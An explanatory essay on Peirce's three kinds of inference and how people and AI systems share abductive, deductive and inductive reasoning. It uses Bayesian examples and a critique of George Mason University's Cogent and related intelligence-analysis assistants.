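# Dividing abduction, deduction and induction between a human analyst and an AI assistant

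## The three kinds of inference and what it means to divide them

Abduction, deduction and induction are the three kinds of inference that take an inquirer from a puzzling observation to a conclusion about its cause. Abduction is forming a hypothesis that would explain the observation if it were true. Deduction is working out what else should be observable if it is. Induction here means judging how far the evidence supports each hypothesis. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named abduction and arranged all three as stages of one process. People did all of this themselves for most of history, but language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text in reply to instructions) can now do parts of each stage. Analysts, doctors and scientists have begun to hand some stages over and keep others. Which mistakes they catch depends a good deal on how they divide the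 work.

*From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of research on language models and hypothesis discovery, describes someone who comes home to a wet floor and thinks of two explanations, a leaking pipe and a spill. Coming up with these explanations is abduction, and together they form her hypothesis set, meaning the explanations she is considering at that moment. Suppose it is the kitchen floor. She uses deduction to work out what each explanation predicts. If the pipe under the sink leaks, the cupboard around it should be damp and the water should come back after she mops. If a housemate spilled a glass, the floor should stay dry after she mops. She mops, waits until evening and finds new water. Judging that this counts heavily against the spill, and in favour of the leak without proving it, is induction.

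### Peirce's stages of inquiry

Peirce worked on these ideas for some fifty years and changed his mind about them. In his early writings, induction meant arguing from a sample to a population, for example from every ball drawn from an urn being red to all the balls in the urn being red. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he used the word for the whole process of testing a hypothesis. The later sense is the one that fits the kitchen example.

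Peirce gives his mature account in *A Neglected Argument* (1908), a draft article available on the manuscript-transcription site FromThePage. Inquiry starts when an experience contradicts an expectation. The inquirer considers this surprising fact until a conjecture arises from which it would follow. Peirce here calls this first stage retroduction, another of his names for abduction, and acknowledges that it secures little. The inquirer may regard the conjecture as only a question worth asking or may feel an "uncontrollable inclination to believe" it, but in either case it still needs to be tested.

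In the FromThePage transcription, the second stage begins with the hypothesis rather than the original observation. The inquirer makes the hypothesis as distinct as possible, then lists the experiences that would follow if it were true. In the third stage, the inquirer compares those consequences with what happens and decides whether the hypothesis is right, needs a minor change or must be rejected. Peirce wanted this stage to end with the inquirer appraising each test singly, then the tests in combination, then the appraisals themselves.

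In another draft leaf on FromThePage, he adds the condition that the inquirer must choose the proposition to be tested beforehand, since otherwise the reasoning "degenerates into Retroduction". This condition is easy to break. Someone who looks into the cupboard first, sees a rust stain, and only then decides that a leak would have left one has made another guess and tested nothing.

The stages also repeat, so a division of labour has to cover the second pass as well as the first. The inquirer goes back to deduction for further predictions if the earlier ones hold, or to abduction for a new hypothesis if they fail. What people loosely call "revising" a hypothesis can be either induction or abduction. In He and Chen's example, someone who has seen 99 white swans in Texas believes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one in New York. Retreating to "almost all swans are white" is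 induction, because it only lowers the confidence in an old idea, while proposing that a swan's colour depends on its habitat is abduction, because the idea is new.

Peirce concluded that deduction and induction add nothing positive to the final result of an inquiry: "Deduction Explicates; Induction evaluates". In his view, all of the content comes from abduction, so an inquiry can only end on an explanation that some person or machine has proposed.

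### Two meanings of abduction

Modern philosophers mostly use "abduction" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) separates a historical sense, in which explanatory reasoning generates hypotheses, from the now dominant one, in which it justifies them. The modern sense is also called "inference to the best explanation" and means accepting whichever of several candidate explanations best explains the evidence.

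Peirce's own formula fits neither of the two well. It runs roughly as follows: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so this inference cannot be where A came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes a possible repair that Frankfurt considered, in which abduction means adopting a hypothesis as worth testing. Frankfurt rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact, and all of them would qualify. The entry replies that many hypotheses may entail a fact while only a few explain it satisfactorily, which seems fair.

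So "abduction" has meant inventing a hypothesis, shortlisting it for a test, and accepting it as the best available. The ambiguity matters when two parties share the work. Suppose a language model lists twenty possible causes of a wet floor and a person picks one. Whether the model or the person did the abduction depends on whether the word means generating hypotheses or selecting one. Some of the dispute over whether language models really abduce comes from the same ambiguity.

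He and Chen prefer Peirce's usage because it gives each phase of the work its own name. They also complain that "best" is ambiguous and that inquirers rarely reach a best explanation in one go. In Peirce's usage, abduction means proposing hypotheses, and choosing among them once the evidence is in belongs to induction. (Cogent, a George Mason University program for intelligence analysts, has its own version of the three steps.) Shortlisting is a separate decision, which Peirce treated under what he called the economy of research. Tests take time and money, so somebody has to decide which hypotheses to test first.

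### What a failed prediction refutes

In the kitchen example, the homeowner opens the cupboard under the sink and finds it dry. The leak hypothesis could still be true, because the prediction of a damp cupboard also assumed that the leaking pipe runs inside the cupboard and not behind its back panel. A premise that the inquirer needs to get from a hypothesis to something observable is called an auxiliary assumption. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. When a prediction fails, they learn that at least one member of the group is wrong, but not which one.

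Astronomers have faced this problem with both outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist; the fault was in Newton's theory, and general relativity later provided a satisfactory explanation.

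How far a failed prediction should lower confidence in the hypothesis depends on how firmly one held each belief beforehand. If 80 of 100 kitchens like this one have a leak, and the pipe runs behind the panel in half of all the kitchens, then 40 kitchens have a leak and a damp cupboard. The other 60 have a dry cupboard, but 40 of those also have a leak, so a dry cupboard should lower confidence in the leak only from 80 to 67 percent. If instead the pipe runs inside the cupboard in 95 percent of kitchens, just 4 of the 24 dry ones have a leak, and confidence should fall to 17 percent. Gershman (2019) argues more generally that people can rationally keep a central belief after a failed prediction, provided the belief was strong to begin with and the auxiliary explanation makes the anomaly probable.

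A person who proposes a hypothesis and leaves the deriving to a machine may never see the auxiliary assumptions. These can be implicit in a choice of dataset or a line of code, and the machine returns a judgment on the hypothesis alone.

### Bayes' rule and the hypothesis nobody listed

The counting in the last example is an informal use of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence:

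P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if H is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis in the set, so the posteriors sum to 1 whatever the set contains.

By evening there is new water on the floor in front of the refrigerator, well away from the sink. The homeowner starts from even odds between leak and spill. Water from a leaking pipe would usually collect nearer the sink, so she gives this finding a likelihood of 0.2 under the leak hypothesis. Under the spill hypothesis, new water would require a second accident on the same day, so she gives the finding 0.05. Then a neighbour asks whether the refrigerator's drain might be blocked, which would put water in that spot nearly every time.

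| Hypothesis set | Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses | Leaking pipe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| | Spill | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Three hypotheses | Leaking pipe | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.29 |
| | Spill | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| | Blocked refrigerator drain | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.64 |

She weighed the leak against the spill correctly in the first calculation. The leak is four times as probable as the spill in both halves of the table, and that ratio is all her evidence could establish about the two. The 0.80 was wrong because it assigned no probability to any other explanation. More evidence of the same kind would have increased the error. If the water returns to the same spot on a second evening, and the two returns are independent, the two-hypothesis calculation gives the leak a probability of 0.94, compared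 with about 0.09 when the drain is included.

Both of her hypotheses made the finding improbable, and P(E) was only 0.125. This suggests that both might be wrong, but dividing by P(E) removes that information from the answer. The evidence against them is weak, because any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one.

Philosophers call this the "best of a bad lot" problem, using Bas van Fraassen's phrase. The best explanation on the list may still be poor if the true one is missing. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton proposed accepting the best candidate only if it is also good enough in itself, but nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough". Adding "none of the above" makes the list complete, but that option makes no definite predictions, so it has no likelihood to put into the formula.

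Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, accept that limit and build a rule around it. They keep a catch-all hypothesis, and when someone thinks of a new explanation, they take it out of the catch-all and leave the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. The step from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the table follows this pattern. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella, assuming that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a careless one 20 percent. All five tests come back positive, which favours carelessness over care by 3.2 million to one. Then she thinks of a hypothesis she had left out, that the test strips are contaminated and her auxiliary assumption that they work is false. In that case, five positives were certain. Even if she gives contamination a prior of only 1 percent and splits the rest evenly between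 the other two hypotheses, its posterior probability is about 98 percent.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that researchers have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternative explanations that the evidence of their day supported equally well. Philip Kitcher answers that the mere possibility of such an alternative is no reason to suspend belief, and that critics should produce one first. Kitcher's position is reasonable for someone who has to act today, but it relies on somebody looking for alternatives, and whether anyone does depends partly on how people and machines share the work.

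### Dividing the steps between a person and a machine

Engineers say a person is "in the loop" when an automated process can't continue until that person acts, and "on the loop" when the person watches the process and can intervene. If a household assistant diagnoses a leak and waits for the homeowner's approval before calling a plumber, she is in the loop. If it calls the plumber and messages her so that she can cancel, she is on the loop. The same person can be in the loop for one step of an inquiry and on it for another.

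Neither position guarantees that she exercises any judgment. One hazard is anchoring, which is staying too close to the first hypothesis or figure one has seen. If the assistant says "leak" first, she may never consider the refrigerator, and if she says "leak" first, the assistant may elaborate on leaks. The other is automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to its rejection. A homeowner shows this bias if she has seen the puddle in front of the refrigerator but still approves the plumber because the assistant put the probability of a leak at 80 percent. Anchoring can do harm before anyone weighs the hypotheses, by keeping the set small, while automation bias can occur only once the machine has produced an output.

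Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, worries that the common design in which an AI system recommends an answer and then defends it can leave users relying on the system too much or too little. Koon favours an alternative from earlier work, in which the person supplies the hypotheses and the system finds evidence for and against them. This should help against automation bias, since the system gives no recommendation to accept, but it doesn't help the homeowner who never thought of the drain. According to automation research that Koon cites, people and machines working together rarely split a task into cleanly separable functions. A person who rewords a question after reading the first answer has already influenced the machine's proposals, so any statement of who did which step is partly approximate.

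Three questions are still worth asking about any such arrangement. The first is who does each step, including choosing which hypotheses to test and proposing new ones after a prediction fails. The second is who can see each step, and whether the person gets all the hypotheses and the auxiliary assumptions or only the winning hypothesis and its score. Even a full list will not show her what is missing from it. The third is who can reverse each step, and how easily. If she has kept her likelihoods, she can add the blocked drain to the table in a minute, but if the plumber has already opened the wall, recalculating will not undo the damage to the plaster.

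## An analyst proposes explanations and Cogent scores the argument

Cogent is a program that helps an intelligence analyst argue from scattered evidence to a conclusion. The analyst proposes possible answers to a question, and the program sets out the argument for each answer as a tree and calculates how strongly the evidence supports that answer. Gheorghe Tecuci, David Schum, Dorin Marcu and Mihai Boicu developed Cogent at George Mason University in Virginia as one of a series of assistants. Earlier ones include TIACRITIS, which began as a way to teach analysts critical thinking, and Disciple-CD. A later one, Co-Arg, brings other analysts into the argument.

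Each of these programs contains an ontology (a structured vocabulary of the kinds of things in its domain) and a set of if-then rules, and none is a language model. An analyst can therefore trace every score to a judgment that somebody entered or a rule that somebody taught the program.

In *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019) call abduction "evidence in search of hypotheses", deduction "hypotheses in search of evidence" and induction "evidentiary testing of hypotheses". In their summary, abduction shows that something is possibly true, deduction that it is necessarily true and induction that it is probably true. These three steps of inquiry repeat, as in Peirce's account.

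### The missing canister

The group has used the same invented case since at least 2010, when Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues presented it at a conference on semantic technology for intelligence and defence. Their textbook, *Intelligence Analysis* (2016), covers it most fully. An analyst reads in the Washington Post that a canister of radioactive caesium-137 has gone missing from a company in Maryland. It suddenly occurs to her that someone may set off a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material, in the Washington area. *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2011) names her Mavis.

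Nobody will take Mavis seriously until she fills in the steps between the article and the bomb. The canister may be missing. If so, someone may have stolen it, the thief may belong to a terrorist organisation, and the organisation may build a bomb and set it off in Washington. Each step has alternatives. Willard, the reporter, could be mistaken or lying. An employee could have misplaced the canister, or used it in a project without signing it out. The thief could be a competitor or a member of staff, and the target could be New York. Mavis uses her imagination to come up with these explanations, which is abduction.

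She then uses deduction, working upwards from the first step. If the canister is missing from the warehouse, it must have been there before, it must not be there now, and nobody can have checked it out. To look for evidence of each, she contacts Ralph, the warehouse supervisor. He reports that the register lists the canister as present, that nobody at the company checked it out, and that it is not in the hazardous materials locker. He adds that someone appears to have forced the lock.

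For induction, Mavis attaches each of Ralph's statements to the condition it bears on and rates its relevance and credibility. If his statement that nobody checked the canister out is true, the condition it bears on is met, so she rates its relevance "certain". She rates its credibility only "very likely", and the program gives the condition the lower of the two ratings. The three conditions are rated "very likely" or "almost certain". Since all three must hold, the program again takes the lowest rating and concludes that the canister is very likely missing.

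The same cycle then starts one level up, with theft, misplacement and use in a project as the hypotheses. A security camera shows a person loading a container into a rented truck. This suggests a scenario in which a truck entered the site, someone took the canister from the locker and loaded it, and the truck left. To test this scenario, Mavis checks the guard's records, which show a panel truck in the car park the day before the company discovered the loss. A locksmith confirms that someone forced the lock, and did it clumsily. The company's vice president for operations says that nobody took the canister for a project. Mavis finds no evidence that anyone misplaced it, and she and the program conclude that someone very likely stole it with the truck. The textbook leaves who took it and why to later exercises, so this worked example stops before testing the bomb hypothesis.

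Two steps of the argument need more support than they get. Ralph says that the canister is not in the locker, but the condition is that it is not in the warehouse, so this step assumes that nobody left it on another shelf. Mavis also dismisses misplacement because she has no evidence for it, although the textbook describes no search that would have found any. A colleague could notice both gaps by looking at the tree, which is an advantage over an analyst doing all her reasoning in her head. The program does not detect these gaps, and it would not detect that the truck's licence plate is MDC-578 in the guard's record and MDC-678 in the conclusion. This is surely a misprint, and it survived from the 2011 paper into the textbook. It has no effect on the score, because the program combines the ratings that people attach to statements without checking the statements' content.

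### Which explanations a program can propose

Mavis did the abduction here, but the group thinks programs can do some kinds. Their claim rests on two older classifications. The semiotician Umberto Eco sorted abductions by how much the inquirer already knows. In *overcoded* abduction she knows one rule that would explain the observation, for instance that stolen things go missing, and infers that a theft is possible. In *undercoded* abduction she knows several such rules, since things also go missing when people misplace or borrow them, and she selects one. In *creative* abduction she has no relevant rule, only a hunch. In *meta-abduction* she acts on a chain of guesses before she can check each one, as Mavis would if she demanded the evacuation of Washington because of the article.

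The philosopher Paul Thagard sorted abductions into four kinds by what the inquirer proposes. In the *simple* kind, she explains a thing's behaviour by putting it in a class whose members all behave that way. In the *existential* kind, she proposes that something unobserved exists, such as a thief. In the *analogical* kind, she adds to an existing hypothesis something that accompanied it in the past. For example, if earlier thefts of radioactive material involved an insider, this one may too. In the *rule-forming* kind, she proposes a new generalisation, perhaps that staff at this company routinely move canisters without signing for them.

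Schum showed in 2001 that the two classifications are independent, so crossing them gives 16 species of abduction. Tecuci and colleagues claim that a program can perform six of these: the simple, existential and analogical kinds, when they are overcoded or undercoded. They give simple creative abduction as an example that requires human imagination, and do not classify the other nine individually. In all six, someone has already put the relevant rules into the program, which then runs them backwards from effect to cause. The claim is modest and believable, but it is little guide to what programs can do when they draw on large amounts of text instead of hand-taught rules, and the group was not writing about such programs.

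Often no single item of evidence suggests the right hypothesis, but two or more together do. *Intelligence Analysis* gives the number of combinations of two or more items among N as 2^N − (N + 1). For 10 items that is 1,013, and for 100 it is about 1.27 × 10^30, more than any computer could examine. The textbook therefore relies on the analyst's experience to pick the combinations worth considering.

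Hypotheses can also multiply, so the group's method is to propose them in short steps and test after each step. Suppose an observation has three possible causes, each of those has three possible causes, and each of those has three more. A program that went straight to the third level would have to investigate 27 hypotheses. If it instead tests the three at the first level, keeps only the most promising one, and repeats this at each level, it investigates nine.

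This shortcut can discard the most probable explanation. Suppose theft has a probability of 60 percent and misplacement 40 percent. The program keeps theft and then compares possible thieves, with terrorists at 25 percent, a competitor at 20 and an employee at 15. It settles on terrorists, although misplacement, which it has already dropped, is more probable than any of the three. An analyst might still have good reason to investigate terrorists, because a dirty bomb would be much worse than a lost canister. But the program selects branches by probability alone, regardless of how serious the consequences would be. If misplacement had started at 60 percent, it would have dropped theft, and the possibility of a bomb with it.

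### How the scoring works

The trees come from law, where the American jurist John H. Wigmore (1863–1943) drew charts to show how a mass of evidence in a trial bears on the final question. He graded the links in words such as "strong force" and "weak force". Cogent puts the hypothesis at the top and the arguments for and against it below. Each argument consists of simpler hypotheses, which the analyst keeps dividing until they are simple enough to judge directly from evidence.

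Each item of evidence then has three properties. Credibility, which the earlier papers call believability, is how probable it is that the item is true. Relevance is how probable the hypothesis would be if the item were true. Inferential force is how probable the hypothesis is on the basis of this item alone. The analyst judges the first two and the program calculates the third:

force = min(credibility, relevance)

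Where several items favour the same simple hypothesis, the program takes the strongest:

combined force = max(force of item 1, force of item 2, …)

Further up the tree, a hypothesis gets the minimum of its parts' scores if all the parts must be true, and the maximum if any one of them is enough.

Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, in *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS* (2013), express scores in words, on a scale that runs from "no support" through "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain" to "certain". In their example, one item of evidence has a relevance of "likely" and a credibility of "very likely", so its force is "likely". A second item has a force of "almost certain", so the maximum of the two is "almost certain". The evidence against the hypothesis makes its negation "likely". The program weighs this against the supporting evidence in what they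 call an "on balance" judgment and rates the hypothesis "very likely".

Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, in *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2020), use a finer scale with percentages. "Likely" is 55 to 70 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Everything from 0 to 50 percent is "lacking support". This seems to be a weakness in a warning system, because a dirty bomb with a 40 percent chance of going off would get the same label as one with no chance.

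The group uses the minimum because an item has to be both relevant and credible to convince anyone, and the maximum because one highly relevant and highly credible item is enough to convince. The reason for the maximum is true, but it covers only the case in which such an item exists. Analysts need help most when they have several middling items and no decisive one.

### Testing the rule

Suppose two independent items of evidence are each three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule, each item multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 3. If the analyst starts from even odds, the first item raises the probability to 75 percent, the top of the range that Tecuci and colleagues gave for "likely" in 2011, and the second raises it to 90 percent. Under the maximum rule, any number of items that each make the hypothesis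 "likely" leave it "likely".

| Independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Odds, starting from even | Probability | Score by the maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | likely |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | likely |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | likely |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 99% | likely |

The gap is larger for hypotheses that were initially improbable. Relevance in Cogent is the probability of the hypothesis given the item, so it already includes the analyst's prior probability. If she started at 10 percent, an item that raises the probability to 75 percent must have a likelihood ratio of 27. A second independent item of the same strength would raise it to about 99 percent, but Cogent would still return "likely".

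The maximum rule does better when the items are not independent. Two items bear on whether the canister has left the warehouse, presumably Willard's article and Ralph's report about the locker. If Willard got his story from Ralph, the article adds nothing, and an analyst who multiplied would count Ralph twice, while one who took the maximum would count him once. Analysts often can't tell whether two reports go back to a single source, so ignoring the second report is at least cautious. This seems a better defence of the maximum than the one the group offers, though it supports using the rule only for suspected duplicates.

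Another difficulty is that items of evidence can be weak separately but strong together, which *Intelligence Analysis* calls evidential synergism. The textbook gives an example from before September 2001. European sources reported that terrorists would try again to destroy the World Trade Center, this time with airliners. Flying schools in the United States reported students who paid in cash and wanted to learn to steer heavy aircraft but not to take off or land. Neither report meant much by itself, and according to the textbook the agencies concerned apparently did not share them. If an analyst had put both in her tree as separate items under the same hypothesis, the maximum rule would have counted only the force of the stronger one.

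An analyst can work around this by entering the combination as a separate argument with its own relevance. The 2019 version of the theory includes similar combinations for rating a witness. Competence, truthfulness and accuracy together make the testimony "certain", competence and truthfulness without evidence of accuracy make it "likely", and truthfulness alone makes it "barely likely". But someone has to judge each combination in advance, and three indicators have seven possible combinations while ten have 1,023. Someone also has to notice that the two items belong together, which was the hard part in 2001.

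The minimum rule, by contrast, tends to give probabilities that are too high. A hypothesis that needs several things to be true can never be more probable than the least probable of them, so the minimum is the highest probability it can have. The 2013 paper has an example in which a foreign informant, code-named Wallflower, gives a report that one officer records, another person translates, and a third edits and passes on to the analyst. The program takes the lowest credibility among the informant and the four operations on his report. If each of the five is 90 percent reliable and their errors are independent, the report reaches the analyst intact and true 59 percent of the time. On the 2020 scale that is "likely", but the program would return "very likely".

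The rule is right in some cases here too. The three conditions for the canister being missing depend heavily on Ralph's word, and the textbook says that Ralph might have stolen it himself. If his honesty determines whether the conditions hold, the probability that all three hold is close to the probability of the weakest, and multiplying their probabilities would give too low a figure. The scores can be too low when independent items support the same conclusion and too high when independent links must all hold. The analyst can't tell from the verbal label which error has occurred, and she can't count on the two cancelling out.

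Tecuci and his colleagues don't use Bayes' rule because, they say, evidence is always incomplete, usually inconclusive, often ambiguous, mostly conflicting, and of uneven credibility, and no single system of probability handles all of this. They take their minimum and maximum from both fuzzy logic, which works with imprecise terms such as "likely", and Baconian probability, named after Francis Bacon, which also considers how many relevant questions the evidence has left unanswered. In their illustration, the other systems could all favour one hypothesis on the evidence so far, but a different one could turn out to be true. The Baconian view would at least have warned the analyst that many questions remained unanswered.

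That is a good argument for showing unanswered questions alongside the score, as the tree does. It doesn't support using the maximum, which stays the same however much favourable evidence is added to the strongest item. Tecuci and colleagues add in the 2013 paper that intelligence questions are one of a kind, and that the standard axioms of probability apply only where one can count cases. Bayesians who treat probability as a degree of belief would reject this, and routinely assign probabilities to single events. The group's comparison with courts is more persuasive. Lawyers have tried for centuries, without success, to put numbers on standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt".

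The strongest reason for the simple rules is that they save the analyst from supplying what the 2013 paper calls "very large numbers of probability assessments". In a full Bayesian network, a hypothesis that depends on five yes-or-no factors may need 32 separate probabilities, one for each combination, and an analyst with a deadline will not estimate them carefully. One option in between is for the analyst to give each item of evidence a rough likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios only where she believes the items are independent. This would take about as many judgments as Cogent already requires.

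### What the bias checks can see

According to Tecuci and colleagues, Cogent can detect three biases in an analyst's work. Confirmation bias is looking only for evidence that supports what one believes. Satisficing is taking the first hypothesis that seems good enough. The third is failing to consider how complete the evidence is. These biases can appear in an argument tree as one side of an argument with nothing under it, a question with a single answer, or a branch that ends without evidence.

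The 2013 paper explains the last of these in most detail. If a conclusion needs several conditions and one of them has no evidence, the analyst can see the gap. She can then assume different scores for that condition and see how the hypothesis's score changes. Because the program takes the minimum, a score of "no support" for one necessary condition reduces the hypothesis to "no support". This should discourage her from trusting a small body of evidence just because it is consistent.

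The tree also helps when a source turns out to be unreliable. The paper's example is Curveball, an informant whose evidence some analysts kept believing after others had discredited it. In TIACRITIS an analyst lowers the credibility of the item once, and the program recalculates every hypothesis that depends on it. The program also records what the analyst knew and assumed at the time, so later reviewers of a failure can see whether she could have foreseen it. Any scoring rule applied to the same tree would provide these benefits, not just the minimum and maximum.

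Other biases leave no such mark. An analyst who lists three answers passes the satisficing check even if the true answer is not among them. An analyst who dislikes a witness can rate his credibility low and give a reason. In the 2011 version of TIACRITIS, the analyst chose how to combine the scores at the upper levels (minimum, maximum, average or weighted sum) after assessing the simple hypotheses, so she could see roughly where each choice would lead before she made it. Peirce wanted inquirers to decide beforehand what they were testing, and it would make sense to choose the formula beforehand too.

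Tecuci and colleagues also argue that biases in estimating numerical probabilities, including anchoring, are "either irrelevant or not directly applicable" because analysts using TIACRITIS never give a number. This is hard to accept, because someone who hears a colleague say "very likely" can stay too close to that phrase, just as she can with "85 percent". The group's advice that analysts compare and debate their trees is better protection, provided each analyst builds her own tree before seeing anyone else's.

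### An expert teaches the agent, which then does all three steps

Cogent and three later systems use the same theory but divide the work very differently. With Cogent, the analyst proposes the answers and judges the evidence, and the program does the calculation. In the later systems, an expert works through a case once while the program learns rules from it. In new cases, the program then proposes answers, derives their consequences and weighs the evidence by itself.

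CAPIP, a prototype for surveillance, watches for alerts such as the loss of a ship's tracking signal. It generates possible explanations, such as that the ship is secretly transferring goods, fishing illegally or hiding from pirates. It then searches for evidence to decide between them. CAAPT does the same for intrusions into computer networks. It targets "advanced persistent threats", groups of attackers, many of them state-backed, who adapt to a network's defences to stay inside. Detecting them requires reasoning over many weak signs, and organisations have more alerts than their experienced staff can investigate. A security operator can supervise CAAPT ("on the loop") or work with it ("in the loop").

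The third system, MASH, is also for surveillance, and Tecuci and colleagues describe in detail how an expert trained it. The expert first analysed whether an invented country, Bogustan, was making chemical weapons. Bogustan had almost finished a chemical plant of unknown purpose, and a routine reconnaissance flight had detected heat there. His analysis contained 44 hypotheses and 29 items of evidence, and MASH learned 24 rules from it.

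To teach one rule, the expert argued that Bogustan had security reasons to make the weapons because it needed them against an enemy, Halifaza. He justified this step by pointing to a fact in the ontology, that Bogustan has Halifaza as an enemy. MASH replaced the names with variables and worked out how far the rule might extend, from a cautious version that applies to countries to a bold one that applies to any "actor", a category that also includes organisations. The program keeps both limits and narrows the gap between them as it processes more cases. It can thus learn a rule from one explained example, whereas statistical learning would need many examples, which do not exist in this field.

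The group then gave MASH a second invented country, Shamland, with a uranium enrichment plant that was giving off heat. MASH produced the analysis automatically and the expert checked it. Of the 24 rules, 20 applied correctly. One of the other four, the rule about enemies, produced an argument that Shamland might want uranium for its security, but left out that Shamland also sought political dominance over a neighbour, Agressia. The expert added an exception to the rule and taught a new one for cases of dominance. In all, MASH learned four new rules from Shamland.

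Twenty out of 24 is a reasonable result for a program that had seen one case, but the kind of error matters more than the number. The step the expert corrected contained nothing false but left out a reason. He noticed the omission because he was going through the analysis to correct it and already had views about why states seek nuclear weapons. An operator on the loop, with many alerts to watch, would have to notice a missing reason in an argument that otherwise looked sound. The tree's transparency helps much less with finding a missing reason than with finding a bad step.

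Similarly, the creative part of abduction takes place during the teaching, and afterwards the program can propose only the hypotheses its rules allow. If CAPIP's rules covered only smuggling, illegal fishing and piracy, and a ship's transmitter had broken, the program would rank those three explanations, all of them wrong. An analyst using Cogent works on each new case and could think of the broken transmitter, whereas the trained agents would miss it unless someone had thought of it beforehand or stepped in.

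Tecuci and colleagues report one experiment with CAAPT. They used malware from APT1, which the security company Mandiant described in 2013 as a Chinese cyber-espionage unit, and followed part of the history of the group's tools through four malware families and their variants. They simulated infections on isolated virtual machines and ran CAAPT against them. After the expert trained the agent on one piece of malware, it detected variants of that piece and needed limited further training to detect other members of the family. It detected the intrusions rapidly, through an analysis that was rigorous and transparent "as judged by the training expert".

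This result suggests that the rules capture something more general than a single program's fingerprint, which an agent needs if attackers keep changing their tools. But the expert who judged the analysis had also taught the agent, and he would tend to find reasoning like his own convincing. The paper gives no detection rates in its summary of the experiment and does not mention false alarms. The false alarm rate is at least as important as the detection rate for a system meant to spare people too many alerts.

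### The lack of independent evaluations

Co-Arg offered the best chance of an outside test. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the CREATE program in January 2017 to improve analysts' reasoning with crowdsourcing and structured methods. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists George Mason, Monash, Melbourne and Syracuse universities as the main contractors. George Mason University announced a $7.4 million contract for Co-Arg. Its crowd component, Argupedia, lets a lead analyst ask other experts about small parts of a hypothesis, and the software assembles and weights their arguments. This could help with Cogent's main weakness, since a colleague may think of an explanation that the lead analyst missed. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes the aim as better analytic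 results that both experts and novices can understand more easily.

IARPA evidently meant to test the methods on a large scale, because *Help Shape the Next Generation of Intelligence Analysis Tools*, in Decision Science News, called for thousands of volunteers. However, nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of Co-Arg, Cogent or any of the other George Mason systems. *Intelligence Value*, IARPA's own account of CREATE, says that the program ended in February 2020 and reports no result for Co-Arg. The only trial of Co-Arg on public record is an informal one described in Verbiest's *Solving problems with Co-Arg*, a 2018 article in George Mason's student newspaper. It reported that students at California State University, San Bernardino, were using Co-Arg in their courses and sending feedback to the developers.

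Two of the rival projects did publish studies. Melbourne's platform, SWARM, lets groups of analysts write and improve reports together. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* describes a large study of whether professional analysts reason better in their reports on a platform of this kind than with their organisations' usual tools. According to the University of Melbourne, SWARM was the only project that CREATE offered continued funding. Co-Arg's developers therefore lost the chance of a second round of tests within the program, but the decision is not evidence that Co-Arg failed, since the funder may have had many reasons for it.

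Monash's system, BARD, is the more useful comparison for the scoring rule. Its users express their knowledge as causal Bayesian networks, and the software combines evidence by Bayes' rule. *Individuals vs. BARD* reports an experimental evaluation of the system. CREATE was funding BARD and Co-Arg at the same time, so it could have given analysts the same cases, with known answers, and compared the scores from Co-Arg's rules with those from BARD's networks. If anyone made that comparison, the results do not appear to be public.

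## Intelligence analysts working with language models

Cogent and its successors could work only with explanations that an analyst thought of or that their rules covered. Developers train language models on far more text about coups, thefts and break-ins than an expert could turn into rules, so a model can suggest explanations that nobody prepared for it. Unlike Cogent, which has argument trees, a language model can't show where a suggestion came from. Intelligence agencies have started using language models anyway, and their analysts disagree about how much of the work to give the models.

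### What the CIA is handing over

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency will build AI assistants into the platforms its analysts use (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The assistants will help sort incoming material, flag trends for analysts to examine, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of agents (language models that take several steps on their own and use tools) within a decade. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

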